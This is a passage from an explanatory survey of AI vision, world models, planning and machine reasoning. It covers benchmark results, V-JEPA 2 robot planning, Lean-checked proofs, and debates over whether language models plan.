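The scores from Su and colleagues need more careful interpretation because the questions were selected to be hard for models. They kept a question only if three people independently answered it correctly, and then removed those that models found easy. GPT-6 Astra's failure on a third of the questions therefore overstates how often it fails on visual questions in daily life. The effect of this selection is clearest in counting, where GPT-5.6 Sol got 73% in Roboflow's tests and 10.7% on these questions. In one question, the correct number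 of rings was 106, and GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 in three attempts. Counting that many rings requires patience more than good eyesight. However, the scoring is generous, since one correct answer in three attempts is enough.

Even on these selected questions, GPT-6 Astra solved 84% of the line-tracing problems and 79.7% of the mirror-image problems. The newest models can answer nearly all the questions in some other tests. Gemini 4 Neon, for example, scored 94.0% on Roboflow's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* in November. On scientific images, however, the best model scored 64%, according to Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026). *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026), which follows a decade of progress in describing scenes, warns that its results do not imply human-level performance in every perceptual task. The table supports that warning, since models have caught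 up with people on floor plans but remain far behind on counting.

### One video model, many visual tasks

Language models have replaced many separate programs for translating, summarising and answering questions. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked whether video models could likewise replace separate vision programs. "Zero-shot" means a model gets an instruction but no training for the task. The researchers gave Google's Veo 3 an image as the first frame and a written instruction, and the model generated an eight-second video. To find the edges in a photograph, for instance, they asked for an animation in which the outlines turn black and everything else fades away.

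Researchers tested the video model Veo 3 on 62 tasks, some of which involved physical events such as floating and falling. They ran each task twelve times and judged the results themselves. Veo 3 sharpened a blurred photograph every time and found edges in 92% of attempts. It picked out a blue ball among distracting objects in 75% of attempts, outlined separate objects in 33%, and led a mouse through a maze in 17%. It coloured a black-and-white photograph correctly in only one of twelve attempts.

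The researchers then measured seven tasks more systematically, bringing the total to 18,384 videos. With ten attempts per maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier. In edge detection, Veo 3's best attempts scored 0.77, while the best specialised system scored 0.90. In visual analogies, it could apply a change of colour or size but did worse than guessing at reflecting or rotating an object.

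These results show surprising breadth but little reliability. Many of the figures come from the best of ten attempts, and some from the best single frame, which a user could not identify without already knowing the answer. Scores also varied with the wording of the instructions. In a task about completing symmetrical patterns, the gap between the best and worst wording was 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random ones. Veo 3 could not produce a proper depth map, and when asked to spot the differences between two pictures, it invented some.

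It is also uncertain how much of the work the video model did itself. A language model rewrites the user's instruction before Veo 3 receives it, and the researchers think the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. However, they found that a language model alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably solve the mazes or the symmetry task from the image. Nobody outside Google can check how unfamiliar the tasks were to Veo 3. It outlined objects better against a green background than a white one, possibly because it had learned from green-screen videos. Web videos may also contain demonstrations of other tasks, even if nobody chose them for that purpose.

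### How far vision generalises

Neural networks first became good at recognising objects in new images similar to those they had trained on. By 2015 the best ones made fewer errors on unseen ImageNet photographs than a person who had practised the task. They had much more difficulty when conditions changed, for example from photographs to sketches. OpenAI compared CLIP, which had not trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, with an older network that had the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76.2%. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, the older network's accuracy fell to 25.2% and CLIP's to 60.2%.

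This is partly because the internet contains many sketches, so they were less new to CLIP. CLIP did badly on kinds of images that were rare in its training data. It scored 88% on handwritten digits, an easy test from the 1990s, which is worse than a very simple program that learns directly from the pixels. Broader training data covers more conditions, but a model can still fail outside them on something a child finds easy.

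Vision models can misread new combinations that contradict what usually goes together. Su and colleagues showed models a comic-style speech bubble containing the letters "cirto". GPT-6 Astra read "Grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three attempts, as did three other models. They apparently gave a word that would fit such a bubble instead of reading the letters in it. The same tendency would lead a model to count twelve eggs in a carton that contains only seven.

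Vision models can also take on new tasks from an instruction, which the networks of 2012 could not do. A vision-language model can count eggs, read a label or describe a cat without retraining, and Veo 3 can return its answer as a picture. Taking on new visual tasks still falls short of succeeding in a new area. Segment Anything, for example, can outline every egg in a carton but cannot plan a meal with them.

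### Seeing or reasoning?

A vision-language model can answer a question about an image wrongly because it misperceived the image or because it reasoned badly about what it perceived. If a twelve-egg carton holds seven eggs and the model answers that four are missing, it may have detected eight eggs and subtracted correctly, or detected seven and subtracted wrongly. Researchers disagree about which kind of error now limits these models more. The answer affects whether developers should focus on improving image processing or reasoning.

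Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, ran two experiments on questions that a model had answered incorrectly, to separate failures of perception from failures of reasoning. In the first, a stronger model described each image in detail without knowing the question, and the original model tried again with this description. In the second, the models swapped roles, so the original model described the image and the stronger one answered from that description. Better perception would have helped with the questions answered correctly in the first experiment, and better reasoning with those answered correctly in the second.

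Across four models and 17 benchmarks, the result depended on both the model and the test. On MathVista, which is supposed to test mathematical reasoning with pictures, better descriptions corrected more answers than better reasoning did for all four models. On MME, a general test, better reasoning helped two Qwen models more, while Gemma 3 27B gained much more from better descriptions. The method is limited because some answers can be corrected by either improvement.

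Other studies also differ on whether perception or reasoning is the larger problem. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) traces about 80% of failures on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI to errors in perceiving the grids when they are shown as images. A model that receives the grid as numbers avoids this problem. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tests whether models can learn a visual concept from a few examples. Reasoning remained the larger problem for the Qwen3-VL models and most of the Gemma 4 models even when they were given a perfect description of the objects, but the strongest Gemma 4 model gained slightly more from correct descriptions than from perfect reasoning.

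For the leading models, the best evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who sorted 8,573 failures from 24 models. They attribute 53% to perception, 5% to reasoning, and 41% to a separate category for failures to infer what the picture does not show, such as a hidden quantity or a person's motive. Concluding that five eggs are missing is one such inference, and most people would call it reasoning. If this category is counted as reasoning, the split is 53% to 46%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about where perception ends.

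The two also affect each other. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) finds that as a small Qwen model reasons for longer, its judgements about the image get worse, until they are little better than guesses. Further training largely prevented this. When Guo and colleagues gave models tools to look again at the pictures, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3% on a subset of the questions. Across the four combinations of model and tools they tested, total failures fell from 944 to 759, but mistakes about depth barely changed, from 102 to 101; enlarging part of a flat image does not restore the missing information about distance.

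More reasoning practice may not be enough to fix perception. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Yang and colleagues found that this brought the smallest gains on benchmarks where better descriptions would have corrected the most wrong answers.

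## Models that predict how the world changes

In the kitchen photograph, a glass of milk stands near the edge of the table, next to a cat. A vision system may be able to describe this scene but not predict what will happen if the cat pushes the glass. A world model predicts how a situation will change, especially in response to the actions of the agent using it.

The idea comes from psychology. In 1943 Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry in their heads a small-scale model of reality and of their own possible actions. As 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, explains, such a model would let us try out alternatives and prepare for events before they happen. AI researchers now use the term in at least three ways:

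1. A simulator generates video or a three-dimensional scene that a person or a program can explore.
2. A predictor estimates the results of possible actions, so that a planner can choose between them.
3. An internal representation is knowledge of how the world is arranged that a model picks up while training for something else, such as predicting text.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, says a world model enables an AI agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions", as quoted in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). Fei-Fei Li, co-founder of World Labs, defines the term more broadly. In World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), she distinguishes renderers, which produce images for people to look at; simulators, which produce the state of the world, such as shapes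 and positions; and planners, which produce actions. Her planners include systems that go straight from camera images to robot movements. LeCun's definition would exclude those systems unless they also predict what the movements will do.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains that the term "world model" has come to stand for everything current AI lacks. When the term is used this loosely, people can easily mistake evidence for one kind of world model for evidence of another. For example, a system might generate a convincing video of a falling glass but be unable to choose a movement that would stop the fall.

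### Generating worlds to explore

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates interactive video. A user can ask for a snowy mountain at dusk, explore it for a few minutes and make it rain. Li classes Genie 3 as a renderer because it has no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure. Video generators in general have trouble keeping track of things that go out of view. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes a video in which a dog runs behind a love seat and loses its collar, and the love seat then becomes a sofa.

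World Labs tries to avoid such errors by representing space explicitly. Its model Atlas links each image to the position and direction of the camera, and can produce depth maps and three-dimensional scenes as well as pictures. It can reconstruct a large space from 24 frames of a phone video and generate what a simulated robot's cameras would see there. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) reports an average error of 2.5% in reconstructing scenes, against 2.9% for the best specialised system tested. In 75% to 94% of comparisons with five video models, people preferred how Atlas followed a planned camera path. But Atlas received the path as exact geometry, while the video models received a description in words.

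Neither test measures whether Atlas correctly predicts what an object will do when pushed. Investors have still put a high value on this kind of work. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) puts the price of AMD's deal for World Labs at $8.2 billion.

### How LeCun's design chooses an action

In 2022 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a machine made of separate modules. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) summarises the proposal. A perception module estimates the current situation, an actor proposes actions, the world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores those results. A short-term memory keeps track of events, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

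LeCun prefers a type of world model called the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An embedding, or encoding, is a vector that represents an input, as in CLIP. A JEPA predicts the encoding of a future image instead of its pixels. LeCun argues that people do something similar. We expect a falling glass to break, but we don't predict where every splinter will land.

A robot can plan with such a model in four steps:

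1. Encode. The encoder turns the current camera image and an image of the goal into two lists of numbers.
2. Predict. For a possible sequence of actions, the predictor calculates the encoding after the first action, uses that to predict the encoding after the second, and so on.
3. Score. The program measures how far the final predicted encoding is from the encoding of the goal.
4. Choose. After scoring many sequences, the program picks the best one. The robot carries out its first action, takes a new picture and plans again.

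Meta's V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe, uses this score:

distance = |p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + …

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the numbers in the predicted encoding, and g₁, g₂ and so on are those in the goal's encoding. The planner searches for the actions that minimize the distance.

Suppose a robot has to move the glass away from the edge of the table, and an encoding has only two numbers, the distances of the robot's hand and the glass from the edge in centimetres. (V-JEPA 2's encodings have about 360,000 numbers, and they don't have such simple meanings.) At the start, the encoding is (30, 5). The goal image shows the hand holding the glass 30 centimetres from the edge, so its encoding is (30, 30).

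| Plan | Predicted encoding | Distance from goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | (30, 5) | 0 + 25 = 25 |
| Reach for the glass and grip it, then pull it back 15 cm | (20, 20) | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Reach for the glass and grip it, then pull it back 25 cm | (30, 30) | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The last plan is the best, but its first action makes the score worse. Once the hand has reached the glass, the encoding is (5, 5) and the distance is 50, twice the distance for doing nothing. A planner that looked only one action ahead would therefore leave the glass where it was.

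V-JEPA 2's planner can't try every possible action sequence because there are far too many. It starts with random ones, keeps those with the best scores, generates new ones similar to them, and repeats this several times.

Training a JEPA has a pitfall called collapse. If the encoder turned every image into the same list of numbers, the predictor would always be right, but the encodings would be useless. V-JEPA 2 avoids this by making the predictor aim at the output of a second encoder, a slowly updated copy of the first that training cannot adjust directly. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a project that included LeCun, use a simpler remedy:

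loss = prediction error + 0.1 × spread penalty

The spread penalty is small when the encodings of different images are spread out in a bell-shaped distribution, and large when they are all the same. Their model trains on one graphics card in a few hours and plans in under a second. It performed better than a rival with a large ready-made encoder at pushing a block into place, but worse at the simplest task, moving between two rooms. The researchers suspect that such a simple environment has too little variety for the encodings to spread out properly.

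### Testing the design on robots

Meta trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. In the first, the model learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the encodings of hidden parts of each clip. These videos did not record actions, so in the second stage the researchers trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video paired with the arm's movements. They then tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each. For comparison, they also tested Octo, a model that imitates recorded demonstrations.

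| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a target | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for so little robot data, but the researchers helped the system. Its planner looked only one action ahead, so for picking and placing, they supplied two intermediate images, one of the robot gripping the object and one of the object near its destination. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well. The figures are also rough. V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, even though the first task includes the second.

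The researchers also planned with Cosmos, a model that predicts by generating video. Cosmos needed four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds, and Cosmos failed every attempt at picking up and placing objects. Because generating video is slow, the planner compared only 80 action sequences at a time when using Cosmos, but 800 when using V-JEPA 2. The test is therefore better evidence that predicting pixels takes a lot of computation than that it gives worse predictions.

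Meta's successor to V-JEPA 2 can work without intermediate images. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained the models in *RoboJEPA* on 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot. Given one image of the goal, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping, 50% at lifting and 27% at picking and placing. The last figure is lower than V-JEPA 2's, but the task is much harder without intermediate images. π0.5, a model that follows written instructions, succeeded in 53% of attempts at picking and placing but never at lifting, perhaps because the word "lift" was rare in its training data.

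In simulation, skills appeared in a regular order as the researchers used more computation for training. Models could move the hand to a target after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and move it while holding an object after about 3 × 10²⁰. Getting around an obstacle took between 10²¹ and 10²², and no model could push an object towards a target before about 10²². The pushing task resembles the glass example, because the hand starts and finishes in the same place and only moving the object brings the scene closer to the goal.

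When training covered predictions only two steps ahead, smaller models often beat larger ones on the obstacle task. Larger models did reliably better only after the researchers extended the predictions to ten steps and added sharper images. Prediction errors accumulate from step to step, so a model that predicts the next moment accurately can still be useless for a longer plan. The researchers estimate that, with the original training, more computation would barely have reduced the models' prediction error.

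LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The company has said little about what it will sell. Its head of world models, Michael Rabbat, said it is in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. Rabbat also worked on V-JEPA 2, which still shows more about what the approach can do than anything AMI Labs has announced.

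### Practising inside a model

V-JEPA 2 searches for a good action before every move. The Dreamer systems, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, instead use a world model to train an agent in advance. The model first learns to predict what each action will lead to. The agent then practises using these predictions and becomes more likely to make the choices that earn rewards. Afterwards it can act without searching. However, someone has to define the rewards before the practice begins, while V-JEPA 2 can work towards a new goal image straight away.

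The third version of Dreamer learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes because they have to gather materials and make a series of tools first. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that it was the first to do this from scratch without human examples, and that every agent in the experiment found diamonds within 100 million steps of play. Dreamer 4 learned without playing the real game, by building a world model from recordings of human players and practising inside that model. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it did much better than an earlier OpenAI agent while using a hundredth of the data. Learning from recordings would be especially useful for robots, which can break things when they practise on real objects.

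Dreamer 4 learns to reproduce pixels, which LeCun considers wasteful. But Hafner points out, in the interview material 蒋 presents, that the model also makes its predictions in an abstract space. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether training should require an encoding to contain enough information to recreate the picture. Requiring this uses capacity on irrelevant details, but without it the encoder may discard something the robot needs. Randall Balestriero, who worked with LeCun on LeWorldModel, favours abstraction but considers the biggest unknown to be how useful the retained information is.

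LeWorldModel represents an image with only 192 numbers. Maes and colleagues could reconstruct the general scene from them, though details such as the angle of the gripper were partly lost. They also found that the gap between what the model predicted and what happened rose sharply when objects jumped to a new place, but not significantly when they changed colour. This insensitivity to colour matters little for a robot that pushes blocks, but it could make the model unsuitable for one that sorts fruit.

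### Good directions from a bad map

A language model might learn a world model without anyone designing one, because knowing how the world is arranged helps it predict text about the world. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this idea in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They generated turn-by-turn routes between the start and end points of Manhattan taxi rides, and trained transformers to predict the next turn. Some models learned from the shortest routes, some from shortest routes with random variations, and some from random wandering. Since the researchers had the real street map, they could check whether the models had learned it.

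The models gave good directions, but their knowledge of the streets was incoherent. Someone who knows the map understands that two routes to the same corner can be continued along the same streets, and that routes to different corners usually can't. The researchers tested for both kinds of consistency. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) tries to improve consistency by training a model to predict several turns at once. In its version of the second test, if a turn is legal after one route but not after another, the model should give it a probability above 1% after the first route and below 1% after the second.

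Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by each model's predictions and found that it looked little like Manhattan. The errors mattered on detours, which the models handled badly. A driver with a map can work out a new route from any corner, but a model that has mostly learned which turns tend to follow each other can get lost once it leaves familiar sequences.

Good answers on ordinary routes are therefore weak evidence of a coherent internal map. But these models were small, with at most 1.5 billion weights, and learned only from directions, so the much larger models of 2026 may not have the same weakness. Gemini 4 Carbon matches people at drawing floor plans from photographs, which would be difficult without some consistent representation of the rooms. A language model can also write its world model as a program, as GPT-6 Astra did when it modelled the guards' patrols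 in a maze game. If a street closes, a program with an explicit map can delete that street and search for another route.

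## Logical reasoning and decision-making

Search, such as looking for a route on a map, is one of the oldest methods in the area of AI that deals with reasoning and decision-making. Someone making an omelette faces four kinds of problem that belong to this area:

- Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. All the eggs in the carton are fresh and this egg came from the carton, so it is fresh.
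- Induction goes from known cases to new ones. The last fifty eggs from this farm were fresh, so the next one probably will be.
- Planning finds a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. To make an omelette, break the eggs into a bowl, beat them, and pour them into a hot pan.
- Choice under uncertainty picks an action whose result depends on something unknown. If an egg might be rotten, it may be wise to break it into a saucer first.

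Training a neural network is a form of induction. The classical methods in this area deal mainly with the other three.

### Planning by search

Researchers have long studied planning in the blocks world, a toy problem in which a robot arm rearranges blocks on a table. Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them. The goal is a tower with A on B, B on C and C on the table. The arm can move only one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it.

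A classical planner needs a description of the possible states and actions. In a world of stacked blocks, a state lists what each block rests on. An action has preconditions and effects. For example, moving block C from block A to the table requires that nothing rests on C, and afterwards C is on the table and nothing rests on A. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced this way of describing actions around 1970 in STRIPS, a planner for the robot Shakey.

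The planner then searches for a sequence of actions that ends in the goal. A common method, A* search, adds the number of moves made so far to an estimate of how many are still needed, and always continues from the state with the lowest sum. A simple estimate is the number of blocks out of place, where a block is in place only if it and everything under it are where the goal requires. Three first moves are possible:

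| First move | Moves made | Blocks out of place | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to the table | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C onto B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B onto C | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The planner therefore puts C on the table, then B on C and A on B. Every block out of place has to move at least once, so the estimate is never too high, which guarantees that A* finds a shortest plan.

Some early planners could not solve this small problem because they worked on one part of the goal at a time. If the arm starts by putting B on C, A is stuck at the bottom of the pile. If the arm frees A and puts A on B, it has to take A off again before it can move B.

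Search gets much harder as the number of blocks grows. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, ten have about 59 million, and twenty have about 3 × 10²⁰. A computer that examined a billion arrangements per second would need more than 10,000 years to go through them all. A program can avoid most of this work by using knowledge about the problem. If the arm first puts every block on the table and then builds the towers from the bottom up, twenty blocks never take more than 40 moves. That plan may be longer than necessary, though, and finding the shortest one is hard in general.

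Some planners translate a problem into a list of yes-or-no choices and conditions they must satisfy. In the standard form, 3-SAT, each condition offers three ways to satisfy it. With 100 choices, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. Most computer scientists assumed that the worst-case solving time must grow exponentially, multiplying by at least some fixed factor with each extra choice. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this assumption with an algorithm that a Claude model discovered, whose running time can still grow very fast, but not exponentially. According to the site that hosts the paper, its text is mainly AI-generated and humans understand "some parts" of it.

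### Choosing when the outcome is uncertain

A classical planner assumes that it knows the starting state and that every action works. If the arm sometimes drops blocks, or can't see what is behind a tower, no fixed sequence of moves is certain to succeed. The standard rule for such cases is to choose the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its utility)

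Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated this rule in 1954 with a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it straight into the bowl or check it in a saucer first. Suppose an omelette is worth one point per egg, a ruined one is worth nothing, and washing the saucer subtracts 0.3 points. If the chance of a rotten egg is 10%, breaking it into the bowl has an expected utility of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4. Using the saucer gives 0.9 × 5.7 + 0.1 × 4.7 = 5.6, so the cook should use the saucer.

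| Chance that the egg is rotten | Break it into the bowl | Use a saucer first | Throw it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.88 | 5.68 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 4.9 | 5 |

Breaking the egg into a saucer first lets the cook check it, but this is worth the extra washing-up only if the chance of a rotten egg is between 6% and 70%. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility. But this rule doesn't supply the probabilities or the utilities, which are the hard part of most real decisions.

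### How developers make a reasoning model

The classical methods need someone to write down the states, actions, probabilities and utilities, whereas a reasoning model can start from a description in ordinary language. Developers train such a model in two stages and then let it compute for longer when it answers.

1. Pretraining. A transformer learns to predict the next token of an enormous amount of text, including textbooks, proofs and programs. This gives it a great deal of knowledge, but it rewards likely text, which may be wrong.
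2. Reinforcement learning. The model tries to solve problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that has to pass tests. Training makes the successful attempts more likely.
3. Computation at answer time. The model writes out intermediate steps, tries alternatives and corrects mistakes before it answers. A developer can also run many attempts and select one.

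Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are right. Each right attempt gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. One common training method raises the probability of each token in the right attempts in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and lowers that of each token in the wrong ones in proportion to 0.25. If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

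In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first showing it examples of good reasoning. During training, the model's score on an American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to over 70%, and its answers became much longer, although the reward did not depend on length.

Making more attempts at a problem helps only if there is a way to pick out a correct one. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 20 attempts give an 88% chance that at least one is right. The most common answer is a reasonable guess when the problem is a sum, but someone has to check every step of a hundred-page proof.

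### What a proof checker establishes

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof, and Lean displays the remaining goals until the proof is complete.

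To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, one can write the numbers as 2k and 2m and show that their sum is twice a whole number. The distributive law turns 2k + 2m into 2(k + m), which completes the proof. If someone wrote 2k + 1 for one of the numbers by mistake, the last step would fail and Lean would reject the proof. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks every step, regardless of whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof or how confident they were.

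A proof may also cite any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, a shared library. Formal proofs used to be laborious. Hales led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and the proof took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

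Lean cannot check whether a formal statement says what people meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A Lean version that omits "positive" is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Buzzard also examined the batch of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result.

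A proof can also be unfinished. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows that typing "sorry" in place of a proof makes any goal disappear, even a false one. "Sorry" is meant as a temporary placeholder, so anyone checking a large proof has to make sure that no "sorry" remains.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points determine how far the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. For the primes below a trillion, the estimate is off by 38,263 out of about 37.6 billion. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the range, and the square root of a trillion is a million.

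On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper in English. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, two programs confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

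A 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI appeared on the same day. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. The difficulty with Alpöge's proof is understanding it. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed both versions and is writing a guide for human readers. The 265-page draft of 22 November still relied on thirteen unproved statements.

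Alpöge contributed the approach. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge describes combining two ideas, one of them new, that worked in a simplified setting, and guiding Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) considers Alpöge perhaps the most adept person at getting AI to prove new theorems, but cannot tell how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power.

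### An algorithm nobody had asked for

People contributed something quite different to another 2026 result. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −11, 4 and 7 do in the list −11, 2, 4, 7, 8. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points on a map, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points. Researchers had found only slight improvements over several decades, and two widely accepted hypotheses held that nobody could reduce the exponents.

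Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft from about two years earlier that gives reasons for believing this. Many people had tried and failed to find faster methods, and each problem was equivalent to some 15 to 20 others, so a faster method for one would speed up all of them. The draft states that these reasons were not mathematical evidence.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses, reducing the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent by itself would save about 1% of the steps, so the result's importance is theoretical.

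An Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model to verify and improve some cryptographic methods whose security depended on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster algorithm for solving that problem, producing 16 million tokens without any human input.

The main step is multiplying a tall, narrow table of numbers by a short, wide one, which gives a large square table. The applications need only some of its entries. Earlier methods calculated either those entries one at a time or the whole table. Claude started from a method for the whole table that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, and left out the operations that affected only unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same idea with other multiplication methods, without success.

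The algorithm mattered because human researchers had shown, over many years, how to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into this kind of multiplication, usually to argue that the multiplication must be hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened Claude's result, extended it to further problems and wrote it up for other researchers. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gave a solution to 3SUM about five pages long. Its approach also gave faster methods for finding any odd number of entries, from five up, that add up to zero, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left open.

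### Do language models plan?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, has long argued that language models do not plan. In his view, they produce text that resembles plans in their training data, and they cannot reliably check whether a plan works. His group tested this with blocks-world problems and with a disguised version that keeps the same rules but gives the actions names such as "attack" and "feast", a change that makes no difference to a classical planner.

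Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the standard problems but hardly any of the disguised ones. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the standard problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of problems that needed at least 20 steps. It also usually failed to identify problems that had no solution. A classical planner solved every solvable problem in a fraction of a second.

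Language models soon narrowed the gap with classical planners. Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about as many problems from a planning competition as LAMA, a strong classical planner. Disguising the names in the problems still lowered every tested model's score, but by less than in earlier studies.

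*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, seemed to support Kambhampati. Reasoning models solved small puzzles but failed completely above a certain size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Ten discs take at least 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767, so the test partly measured whether a model could write out an extremely long list without a mistake. In a reply, Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. He added that models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs, which is a sensible approach for a person too.

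The claim that language models cannot plan has therefore not held up. The model that refuted the 3SUM hypothesis had to pursue a goal through millions of tokens, and GPT-6 Astra wrote its own route-finding program in a maze game. Language models still offer no guarantee of finding a correct plan, however. Given a suitable estimate and enough time, A* will find a shortest plan if one exists, whereas a language model can present a faulty plan as fluently as a correct one. The sensitivity to names in 2025 also suggests that these models did not work purely from the rules they were given.

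### Pattern-matching and unfaithful reasoning

Critics have described the reasoning of language models as pattern-matching. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were rather small. Many models subtracted the five kiwis, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. This is a failure of reasoning, although o1-preview's accuracy fell much less than that of the weakest models.

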